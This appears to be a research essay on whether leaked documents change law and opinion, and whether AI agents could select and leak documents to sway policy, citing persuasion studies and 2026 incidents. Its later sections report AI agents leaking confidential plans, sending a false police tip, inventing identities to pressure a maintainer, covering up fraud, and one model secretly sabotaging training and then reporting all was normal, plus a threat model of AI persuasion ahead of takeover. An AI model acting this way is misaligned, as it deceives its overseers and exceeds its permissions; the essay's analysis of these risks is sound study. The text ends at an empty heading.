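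The leak revealed the legal basis for the phone-records programme. On June 5, 2013, The Guardian published a secret court order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group that was itself a Verizon customer, sued six days later. It lost in the first court, but in May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. The section allowed the government to demand records relevant to an investigation, and the judges rejected the argument that everybody's records were relevant because some might prove useful later.

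Without the order, the ACLU would have struggled to sue. People who challenge a surveillance programme have to show that it affects them. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a different programme because the plaintiffs, who included Amnesty International, could not show that the government was monitoring them. Four months later the ACLU could point to an order covering its own phone company.

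Section 215 was due to expire in 2015, so Congress would have had to vote on it even without the leak. But Congress had already renewed it seven times, according to the Second Circuit's ruling in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015). In 2011, Congress renewed it despite warnings from Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of the law. The government could have helped the ACLU just as much by publishing the order Snowden leaked, but it had shown no sign of doing so. Snowden's leak was therefore probably necessary for the law to change when it did, though the expiry date and the lawsuit also mattered.

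This lawsuit depended mainly on one short order among the thousands of documents Snowden took. Congress changed the law when, on Pew's general question, more Americans wanted stronger protection than were worried about their liberties. A releaser who wants to change the law may need a document that a court can use more than it needs favourable polls.

### Did the 2016 emails change votes?

Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the best-known case that the Democratic emails leaked in 2016 changed public opinion. Her 2018 book *Cyberwar* argues that the stolen emails mattered mainly because reporters used them. In the second presidential debate, a moderator asked Hillary Clinton about a leaked remark on having public and private positions. In the third, the moderator quoted her leaked comment about open borders. Jamieson also reports survey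 evidence that people who watched those debates were more likely to think Clinton said one thing in public and another in private.

The debate questions are on record, so the leak's effect on the agenda is beyond dispute. The survey evidence is weaker, since people who watch debates differ from people who don't. Harry Enten of the news site FiveThirtyEight noted in December 2016 that Clinton was gaining in the polls in early October, when interest in WikiLeaks peaked. Her gains could have come from the recording of Trump that appeared on the same day as the first Podesta emails. On October 28, the FBI director announced that he was looking at more of Clinton's emails, a separate matter that many voters may have confused with the leak. *The Simulation of Scandal* adds the unpopularity of both candidates and the country's economic and social divisions to the possible causes.

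The 2016 US presidential election was so close that a tiny effect from the leak could have decided it, but so could many other things. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by a combined total of fewer than 80,000 votes out of nearly 14 million. If about 39,000 voters (0.3%) had switched from him to Clinton in the right places, she would have become president. To distinguish a shift that small from chance, a pollster would have to survey more than 200,000 people before the leak and as many after it. Even then, the polls would not show which of October's events had caused the shift.

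Sceptics sometimes cite a 2023 study by Gregory Eady and colleagues, who found no meaningful link between seeing Russian troll accounts on Twitter and changes in people's attitudes or votes. The study is good evidence about the trolls, but we can learn little from it about the emails, which reached voters through ordinary news coverage.

### Secrets and hostile sources

People may give leaked documents extra weight because they were secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* tested this in three experiments on American foreign policy. In the first, people relied more on secret information than on public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In the second, people rated documents supposedly from the State Department and the National Security Council more highly when they were labeled secret.

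*Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, the experimenters' article in The New York Times, describes an experiment that used two real policy papers from 1995 about stopping a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. In the third experiment, which comes closest to a leak, people thought better of a document when they believed the government had once classified it than when they believed it had always been public.

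This habit is partly reasonable, because officials do classify some valuable information and people often write more frankly when they expect privacy. But a reader of the 400 emails needs to know whether each author's colleagues agreed, and an email's privacy is evidence only that its author may have been candid. All three experiments came from one team, and they concerned government secrets, so the effect may be weaker for company emails.

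A related study, *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024), uses two survey experiments to argue that officials who anonymously reveal selected secrets can increase support for military action, because people infer that the action will succeed. This suggests that an anonymous official source can reassure readers as well as make them suspicious, though the study does not repeat the secrecy experiments.

Naming a hostile source might counteract a leak's effect on opinion, though the closest experiments are on propaganda rather than leaks. In 2020, Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross reported that labelling videos from the Russian broadcaster RT as state-funded could reduce their influence, but only if the label was prominent enough for viewers to notice. In the same year, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks reported that Americans objected much more to foreign interference when it helped the other party. If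 leaks work the same way, naming the source will have the least effect on people who already like what the documents seem to prove.

It is also harder to write a warning about genuine documents than about propaganda. Viewers who learn that Russia paid for a video have a reason to doubt its claims, but learning that Russia stole an email gives readers no new reason to doubt that Podesta wrote it. They should ask instead what Russia kept back. To test whether readers make that distinction, experimenters could show everyone the same real emails, vary only the named source, and ask whether the emails are genuine and whether they are typical.

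### When newspapers held back

Newsrooms faced this problem again in July 2024, when someone calling himself "Robert" began sending Politico internal documents from Donald Trump's campaign. They included a 271-page file on the political weaknesses of JD Vance, Trump's running mate. The New York Times and The Washington Post received material too. In August the campaign blamed Iranian hackers, and US agencies soon agreed. A grand jury indicted three Iranians in September.

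All three outlets reported the hack and described the material in general terms, but did not publish the documents. Politico's spokesman said its editors had judged the questions about the documents' origin more newsworthy than their contents. Matt Murray, the Post's executive editor, said the episode probably showed that news organisations would no longer rush to use any hacked material they were sent.

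Jesse Eisinger, an editor at the investigative outlet ProPublica, thought the news outlets that withheld the Vance file had overcorrected for 2016. In his view, once reporters know a document is accurate, its news value matters more than its source. Vance's old criticisms of Trump were already public, but the file could have shown which of them worried the campaign most. Other critics asked why outlets had treated Podesta's emails so differently. On September 26, the independent journalist Ken Klippenstein published the file, arguing that the public should see it. The social network X suspended him, saying he had exposed Vance's personal information.

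The newspapers lost little by not publishing the file, since it consisted largely of things Vance had said in public. Like the Macron leak, it didn't show what editors would do with stolen proof of a crime. Uren thinks that reporters now treat leaks more sceptically and responsibly than they did in 2009, although wealthy interests still use hacked material to influence policy. This caution also depends on editors suspecting a hack, and an editor who received the 400 emails in the invented case would find no intruder to suspect.

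### Warnings from inside AI companies

Reporters and legislators already receive a lot of material from people inside AI companies. In August 2025, Reuters described an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the next day. California adopted a law on companion chatbots in October, but legislators had introduced the bill in January, so the leak can at most have contributed to its passage. In September, the state also passed a law protecting employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks.

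The warnings became more public in 2026. Jacob Coxon, an engineer, left Anthropic in September and announced it in social media posts that drew worldwide attention. Izaguirre (2026) reports in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down.

On October 5, Coxon told the New York City Council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI. The council had also subpoenaed two other former insiders. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, said companies were already bad at noticing when their systems had the wrong aims, and were getting worse at it (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*).

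Much of this testimony was judgment, which council members could not check. Turner also made claims that someone could check against company records. He said he had sent DeepMind's chief executive 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures for a Pentagon deal, and that Google signed the deal while two senior policy staff were still evaluating the material. Kokotajlo's main example, a group of OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, came from OpenAI's own disclosure.

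Witnesses are also a selected group. People who resign over safety are more likely to be alarmed than colleagues who stay, and the employees whom OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent to the same hearing had reasons to sound reassuring. The council heard from both groups but did not learn what most of the staff believed.

The council's speaker, Julie Menin, called the hearing to consider bills she had already proposed, so the testimony did not put them on the agenda. The bills would require companies to disclose information about their AI tools, require outside approval for AI systems used in the city, and give whistleblowers a share of fines. Coxon's resignation may have helped create interest in them. But the hearing also followed several incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems, including those of federal agencies, as Chen (2026) notes in *NYC Council hearing to put AI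 risks in the spotlight*. A pollster measuring Coxon's effect on opinion would have to separate it from the effects of those incidents and of the executives' own statements.

Menin also invited current and former employees to come forward, "either on the record or confidentially". If the council adopts the payments, it can expect more tips, and probably more weak ones, much as Persson's decision-maker received worse proposals once she became easier to contact. An AI agent could not claim a share of a fine, but it could send company documents to the same address. The council's staff would have little reason to suspect that an agent had chosen the documents, because so many current and former employees could have sent them.

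## Could an AI system do this, and would it?

To turn public opinion against a law by leaking documents, an AI agent would have to read them, choose the ones that would persuade people, and send those to someone who would publish them. Skill and access would be enough if a person had told it to do this, but otherwise it would also need some inclination of its own, which is much harder to test.

### Choosing which facts to reveal

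*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory game in which a persuader tries to win a listener over to one of three proposals. A persuader who tells the listener everything loses. In the version about AI policy, each proposal can raise or lower the safety of large language models (the systems behind chatbots and most agents), the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these effects, but the listener does not know four of them.

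The researchers arranged the facts so that the listener would start out preferring a proposal the persuader did not want, such as C. If the listener learned all four missing facts, they would switch to B, which the persuader did not want either, but if they learned only the right two, they would choose A, as the persuader hoped. In some games the persuader could see what the listener knew and valued, while in others the persuader had to ask or guess.

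The first listener was a computer program that behaved as a perfect naive reader. It answered questions honestly and believed every fact it received. In later experiments people took its place, first with values the researchers assigned to them and then with their own. The persuaders were either people or o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025. They won this often:

| Listener | o3, listener's views hidden | o3, views shown | Human persuader, views hidden | Human persuader, views shown |
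|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

When o3 had to find out what information and values the program had, it did no better than someone revealing facts at random, who would win about 7.5% of games. It asked fewer questions than human persuaders (4.7 a game, compared with 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3, compared with 2.5), probably including some it should have withheld. When o3 could see the program's views, it won about three times as often as people did.

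Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 showed no sign of planning with a theory of mind, which means working out what someone else knows and wants to decide how to change it. They acknowledge that a poor memory for the conversation, or the program's terse replies, could also explain the failure. Either way, o3 could pick the right facts for a listener it understood.

People were easier to persuade than the program. With assigned values and hidden views, o3 asked them only 0.4 questions a game and still won half the time, although the same conversations would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. Listeners often volunteered what they wanted, and some chose a proposal that suited both sides, so their choices were not simply mistakes. The 94% in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from only 18 games. The researchers excluded more than half of the games in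 that experiment because the listener's first choice did not match their stated values.

An agent leaking to the public would be between the two conditions. It could not question a whole electorate, but it could read polls on what people know about a law and speeches in which legislators explain what would change their votes. Developers have released several stronger generations of models since o3, so o3's failure to ask questions is weak evidence about current agents.

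*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) starts from Bayesian persuasion, a theory Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow set out in 2011. It shows that partial disclosure can help a persuader even when the listener knows exactly how the persuader chooses what to disclose. Suppose a legislator will vote against the licensing law only if she thinks it at least 50% likely to be useless, and she now puts that at 30%. A perfect study would turn her against the law 30% of the time. A lobbyist could instead commit to a study that always reports "useless" when the law is useless, and three times in seven when the law would work. This study reports "useless" 60% of the time. Half of those reports are right, so each one raises her estimate to 50%, just enough for her to vote against the law.

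Cheng and You tested persuasion on language models rather than people. One model argued for each of 475 claims taken from collections of human debates, while another rated its own agreement with the claim from 1 to 7. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest persuader, moved the rating of one listener model, Llama-3.1-8B, by 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 over three. GPT-4o moved it by 0.06 and 0.62. Rewarding a much smaller model for successful persuasion increased the shift it produced over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38 points.

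These scores depend heavily on the listener. DeepSeek-R1 moved another listener model, Mistral-7B, by 1.48 points in a single round, and the small model moved it by 1.21 before any training. The 45 people who reviewed 149 of the conversations generally found the Llama model's changes of opinion reasonable, but this doesn't show that the same messages would change the reviewers' own opinions. Cheng and You also found that stronger models repeated themselves less from round to round, and took this as a sign of adaptive disclosure. But a model could also avoid repetition by thinking of new arguments each round, without holding any back.

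*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave models a fixed set of facts so that researchers could see what the models left out. It used 160 invented situations, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. Each model wrote a neutral summary for the person deciding, then another on behalf of an organisation that wanted a particular answer, for example because it was seeking more customers for a financial product. The instructions did not tell the models to mislead.

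Across 12 models and settings, the organisation's goal hardly changed which facts the summaries included. The worst model tilted its selection by only about one fact in every eleven summaries. Instead, the models moved favourable facts earlier and changed the wording, for example by describing a maximum of $8,900 as "just $8,900". For GPT-5.4, the change in wording was equivalent to slanting one more fact in five towards the goal.

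This is more reassuring about summaries than about leaks. Six facts fit easily into a summary, so the models had no need to drop any. An agent picking 400 messages out of 200,000 has to drop nearly all of them, and it cannot soften the wording of an email without forging it, so the main thing it can vary is which messages it selects.

### Large numbers of facts, some of them false

The largest study of AI persuasion found that facts work better than cleverer techniques. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The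 number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between the study's set-ups.

About four in five of the models' claims were accurate, but in the most persuasive set-ups, models made 22 claims per conversation and nearly 30% of them were wrong. A listener therefore heard six or seven false claims, compared with about one in the average conversation. The errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

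In a smaller study, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations moved support by two or three points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Supplying facts was again among the best predictors of success. The researchers told the chatbots to stay factual, but in this study and similar experiments in Canada and Poland, those arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims than the others. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which people running a covert campaign would not disclose.

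More recently, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved opinions by 4.6 points more. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

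Speed seems to explain most of the difference. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as people, the models' claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and they only tied with debaters who had trained against the AI. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had lied.

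When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline would matter little to an agent trying to influence a vote next week, but one trying to change how a country thinks about AI would have to keep persuading people.

Strategic release depends mostly on how far a model can mislead people with true statements. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for it. Belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100, and 23% of the model's claims on the subject were plainly false. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments in a later experiment, the false share fell to 6% and belief rose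 by 4.6 points. About nine in ten of the theories were false, so a model making mostly accurate claims still misled people, though the effect was a little over a third as large.

When a second conversation rebutted the model's false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. This kind of correction would not work against a leak of 400 genuine emails, because the leak contains no false claims to rebut.

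Persuaders who are free to lie seldom mislead people with true statements alone. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports false statements in 51% of conversations with AI persuaders and true but misleading statements in 37%. Human and AI persuaders used misleading truths without any falsehoods in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. That count may be too low because misleading truths are hard to spot. Even so, most of what researchers know about AI persuasion comes from conversations that mix true and false claims, which is a different task from leaking genuine documents.

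Leaking also differs in format from conversation. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with a model were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Someone reading leaked emails in a newspaper is not in a conversation with the model, so an agent that only leaked would lose much of the persuasive advantage that models have shown. It might regain some of that advantage if readers then asked a chatbot what the emails meant.

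### What agents can read and send

The agent in the invented case needs to read the company's mail and send messages to outsiders, and neither permission is unusual. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) mention OpenClaw, software that gives a personal agent broad permissions and tools. Their own tests used agents that could search a laptop's files, email investors and post in a company's chat system. An operator could have a person approve every message that leaves the company. If an agent drafted 300 such messages a day and each took 20 seconds to check, the checking would take an hour and 40 minutes, and someone working that quickly might approve a harmful message.

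AI agents have already contacted outsiders when nobody wanted them to. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had done unintended things on real websites, including some US government agency sites, during tests and the company's own use. In most cases the model had got around a restriction when it should have stopped. Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police a false tip through a website about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam, and the police objected that two months had passed before anyone detected and reported the incident.

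In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, an AI agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. According to an institute statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the agent created fake online identities and used them to press the person in charge of the project to accept the code. That person noticed and refused. The testers had lowered the models' safeguards, according to a CNN report carried by KRDO, but the institute said it had never before seen such severe unprompted deception aimed at a real person.

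Nobody has shown that any of these incidents was part of a campaign to change public opinion. The false tip had no evident political purpose, and an agent came up with the fake identities to get some code approved. Still, inventing several people who all want the same thing is a standard technique in covert influence operations.

### Would an agent leak on its own?

Anthropic also tested whether models would leak confidential information, as part of the same research in which models blackmailed a fictional executive. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes how the researchers gave each of 16 models a goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, and had it handle email for a fictional company. The company then changed direction in a way that conflicted with the goal, and an apparent competitor wrote to ask for confidential plans. The researchers made clear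 that the model would not be replaced if it refused.

All 16 models leaked in at least some runs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked in 4% of runs and GPT-4o in 6%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models leaked in 99% or 100%. In control versions, which removed the pressure to misbehave, Llama 4 Maverick leaked once in a hundred runs and no other model leaked. So the conflict between the goal and the company caused nearly all of the leaking.

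But the researchers had supplied the goal, and a stranger had asked for the documents, which went privately to one recipient. The test did not require a model to decide that the public should see something, or to select material that would change minds. The result matches the press officer's careless instruction in the invented case more closely than an agent with political aims of its own.

In whistleblowing tests, models do something closer to publication. Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh* describes tests in which Claude Opus 4, given unusually wide permissions, sometimes tried to report apparent wrongdoing to regulators, the police and the media. The wrongdoing was fictional, and no report reached a real authority. A benchmark called SnitchBench counts how often models do this. Its scoring rules, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, count emails to a government address or a newspaper's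 tip line but not messages to the company's own compliance office. The score measures whether a model contacts outsiders, so a model that forwarded the entire file would score the same as one that picked the three most damaging pages.

Newer models still do this in some staged settings. Lynch and colleagues put GPT-5.5 on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his company and wanted to hide from investors that he had paid himself $35,000. In one run, the model left the payment out of a letter to an investor and replaced the line that recorded it. In another, it passed facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure. After Marcus told it to stop acting, it warned investors not to rely on his figures.

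The same model both concealed and exposed a fraud in the same scenario, which suggests it has no settled policy of doing either. Other research has focused on concealment. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes agents covering up fraud and even violent crime for the companies they worked for. Agents are therefore unreliable both at keeping an operator's secrets and at revealing crimes to the public.

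### Do models take the side of AI systems?

Another scenario in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* bears on whether models act to protect AI systems. A fictional team was about to train a model in a way that would make it less able to report its own internal states. The agent running the work had objected that this could stop the model from saying it withdrew its consent, but the team had overruled the agent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In one run, it replaced the training data with zeros and then reported that everything had gone normally.

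The other 11 models interfered secretly in only one of their 220 combined runs. Several interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of its 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in seven. With only 20 runs per model, a model that never interfered secretly in the test could still do so about one time in six.

The researchers had written much of Gemini's aim into the scenario, which weakens its consistency as evidence of a firm aim. The agent found messages in which it had already objected twice without success. It also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. Lynch and colleagues had searched for situations that would bring out bad behaviour, and adjusted this one using Gemini 3.1 Pro and another model, so the rates are not estimates of how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

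A model that objects to one training run may also not want laws that favour AI. Researchers could test for that preference by giving agents the same archive of company emails and one of two bills, identical except that one restricts AI agents and the other restricts, for example, pesticide makers. They would ask each agent for a fair selection of emails to brief legislators. If the selections leaned against the AI bill more than the pesticide bill across many archives, the models would have a bias that matters for strategic release, whatever they said about their preferences.

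### Winning support before taking power

Suppose a future system had an aim of its own, and the licensing law stood in its way. One argument is that it would try persuasion long before force. People could still shut it down, so an open attempt to take control would probably fail and bring tighter restrictions. But the officials who set those restrictions answer to voters, who can change their minds. Leaking genuine documents would be fairly safe for the system, because a human employee could plausibly have sent them. If the law then failed, the system would have more freedom to pursue whatever it wanted next.

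The argument depends on the system having an aim that lasts beyond a single task, but the system need not hate people or value power for its own sake. Tests so far give little support for a lasting aim. GPT-5.5, for example, handled Marcus's fraud inconsistently. Many agents also start each job with no memory of the last except notes their operator keeps for them, which makes a long campaign hard to sustain.

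A shared bias could have a similar effect without any plan. Say 10,000 companies each use an agent built on the same model, and each agent has a one in 1,000 chance per year of leaking something that damages the case for regulating AI. The public would see about ten such leaks a year, all favoring the same side, even though no agent knew about the others or remembered what it had done. So the lack of lasting aims is a good reason to doubt that an AI would conspire, but a weaker reason to doubt that leaks would be slanted.

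The argument also assumes that leaking is a good strategy for such a system, which seems doubtful. If the company traced the leak to its agent, it would probably cut off the agent's access, and supporters of the licensing law would have a strong example to cite. A system that wanted more freedom might do better by being useful and waiting for companies to extend its permissions. Leaking makes most sense if a decision is close, the restrictions would be hard to reverse, and the system expects nobody to trace the documents.

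The general public may also be the wrong audience. Snowden's leak helped change the law by giving the ACLU a way to sue. A capable system that had studied such cases might send one useful document to a lawyer instead of trying to shift public opinion.

### Would a misaligned system be especially persuasive?

A misaligned system is one whose aims differ from those its developers intended. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues lists as one risk of persuasive AI that such a system could sway important decisions, including the judgments of its own auditors. A system that can already beat champion debaters would need no special ability to do this.

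It is also easy to make a model more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a small, freely available model draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised its effect from about six points to nine, enough to match or beat a much larger version of GPT-4o. An outsider could do the same, and so could an AI system that can run copies of other models.

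Whether misalignment itself would help depends partly on whether lying helps, and the experiments seem to disagree. Inventing information gained nothing on ordinary political issues, but forbidding falsehoods removed nearly two thirds of the effect on conspiracy theories. This is probably because most political issues have plenty of true points on both sides, while a false conspiracy theory has few in its favour. The licensing law is an ordinary political issue in this sense, so a dishonest system arguing against it would have little advantage over an honest one with the same emails. Training models never to state falsehoods would therefore do little to prevent a slanted leak.

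Reach probably matters more than persuasive skill. If an agent held a full conversation with one voter in every hundred and moved each by 12.9 points, the average across all voters would shift by 0.13 points at first and by about 0.02 several months later. The participants in these experiments were also paid to take part in discussions that typically lasted nine to 14 minutes. A leak can reach millions of people through the news without requiring a long conversation with each of them, though no experiment has measured how far a leak chosen by an AI system would shift their opinions.

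People may also discount an AI system they distrust. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that short messages implying ChatGPT was biased against the reader's party made it 28% less successful at correcting mistaken beliefs. By contrast, the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues cites evidence that merely labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive. Readers of a leak would see neither kind of warning unless somebody already suspected an AI system. In the case of the 400 emails, they would see the names of the managers who wrote them.

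### Getting past editors and other people

An agent can email a newspaper, but people there still have to decide to print what it sends. Such people have often said no, including the InfoWars writer, the three outlets that received the Vance file, and the person in charge of the software project.

Refusals are less of an obstacle to a sender who can try many recipients with little effort. If each of 50 outlets had only a 5% chance of publishing and decided independently, the chance that at least one would publish would be 92%. In practice, their decisions would not be independent, because many editors would have the same doubts about the source. Each extra recipient also makes it more likely that someone will call the company to ask whether the emails are real.

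An agent might get an employee to leak information instead of approaching an editor itself. In staged tests, Lynch and colleagues found that models, among other failures, coached people to disclose confidential information. If an agent sorting the company's mail persuaded an employee that the managers' messages were a scandal and showed her only those, she might take them to a newspaper. She would believe that blowing the whistle was her own choice, and she would not know that the engineers' messages existed.

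## Which covert campaigns about AI have been exposed?

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion and misconduct comes from tests set up by researchers. In 2026, AI systems also appeared in real campaigns whose organisers hid their identities. Chinese operators used ChatGPT to argue against American data centers, a news site written mostly by AI attacked critics of the AI industry, and an AI agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code.

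### Cartoons about electricity bills

In January 2026, several dozen accounts on X posted about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available in a later year. The people behind the accounts posed as ordinary Americans, linked to real news stories about auction prices, and added cartoons of data-center owners getting rich while families opened their electricity bills.

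OpenAI revealed in June that the comments and cartoons came from ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the users wrote their requests in Simplified Chinese and asked for English text aimed at Americans. They connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from China. They asked for comic strips about auction prices, based on a regional newspaper's reporting. They also had ChatGPT polish reports on their own work, and they uploaded a document explaining how they meant to influence public opinion.

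OpenAI concluded from these records that the users probably worked on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. It did not name the company or the clients, or establish whether any official had asked for posts about data centers. The same users tried to get ChatGPT to insult Chinese dissidents abroad, which suggests a government client more than a commercial one. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory attacks on one of the dissidents.

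OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout", meaning the posts hardly spread beyond the operators' own accounts. It gave a formal rating only to a second Chinese campaign in the same report, one that criticised American tariffs. OpenAI placed that campaign in Category One, the lowest level on a scale of how far such operations spread, because it stayed on one platform and OpenAI saw no sign that outsiders had picked it up.

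In late August, X said it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted about AI and energy. Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, searched stored data from suspended accounts for an unusual hashtag visible in X's screenshots. The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts that had drawn no response. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill said some of the posts X showed had already appeared in OpenAI's report.

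His search supports OpenAI's account of what the operators posted and how few people saw it, but cannot confirm where they were, because OpenAI and X hold the technical records. DiResta recalls in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that platforms used to share more with outsiders. In 2022, Twitter (now X) gave researchers the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the American midterm elections. The researchers found that 84% of the 705,864 tweets had no likes. X has not released comparable data on the 200,000 accounts or explained what the other 199,800 were doing.

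### The interests of the company that found it

OpenAI needs data centers to run its models and has argued that the United States must build them to compete with China. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) called the timing of the disclosure convenient for the company. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centers came from a large technology company with a "vested interest" in building them.

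OpenAI reported that the campaign failed, which it probably would not have done if it wanted to exaggerate the threat. Its lead investigator, Ben Nimmo, also told reporters that "the debate existed already", according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). But OpenAI chose what to publish from records that nobody else can read, so its report is itself a selective disclosure. If OpenAI had also caught someone using ChatGPT to post covertly in favour of data centers, outsiders would know only if it told them.

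A few days before OpenAI published anything, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported that some supporters of data centers were already blaming China for opposition to them. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and investor in a huge planned data center in Utah, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers of local protests were working for China. He later said he had no evidence, and he now faces a defamation lawsuit (Richards, 2026, *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*).

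The campaign's ninety posts had no readers, so they cannot explain American opposition to data centers. In a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August, 61% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, up 12 points since February and March, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). X's announcement about the fake accounts got 3.2 million views, which means many more people heard about the campaign than saw it.

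Other foreign accounts may have done better. Axios found that "Indiana Life", a Facebook account based in Bangladesh, had 44,000 followers and repeatedly warned that data centers would harm the state. Its owners may have wanted political influence or just clicks.

Much of the foreign material on this subject is true. Richards examined a wider collection of foreign posts and articles about data centers, which the threat-intelligence company Alethea had compiled. He judged that nearly all of them translated, reposted or reframed the work of American journalists and researchers. Alethea did not dispute this, and told him that foreign actors often don't invent falsehoods, "likely because they have realized they do not need to". It also said it had not tried to measure the posts' effect.

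### A news site with no reporters

In April 2026, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, got an email from a reporter named Michael Chen about an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen would only take written answers, and the email already gave the story's full title. Calvin forwarded it to The Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. Its director, Johnston, concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was almost certainly an AI agent working for a website called The Wire by Acutus.

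The site had published 94 articles since late December, with no bylines or named editors. Johnston ran them through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged 69% as fully AI-written and 28% as partly so, and classed only three as human-written. Such detectors make mistakes, but if humans had written all 94 articles, a detector that wrongly flagged one human-written article in 20 would have flagged about five, not 91.

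The site's own code was better evidence, because its developers had left parts of the private editing page in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. These included a box for background information the AI would use to write a story, a button labelled "Generate Story Draft", and references to an "AI interviewer". Another open web address gave the production history of every article. Typically, someone settled all the problems raised by an automated review within 44 seconds and published the article ten seconds later. The automated reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, but the site published them anyway.

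This is strong proof that AI wrote most of the site and that people hardly checked the results. There is also good evidence that the agent wrote to real people under a false name. *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, describes an email the group received from Chen in February. A Harvard professor who gave the site his views described it online as the work of "independent journalists".

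Many of the site's quotations seem to have come from pages already on the web, and others from anonymous Republican insiders whom nobody can check. Some articles were conveniently timed, such as one attacking pharmacy benefit managers, companies that manage drug coverage for insurers, ten days before President Trump signed a law to reform them. Such timing could be a coincidence, because a site that publishes almost daily on many areas of policy will often publish something shortly before a related decision.

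### Who was paying?

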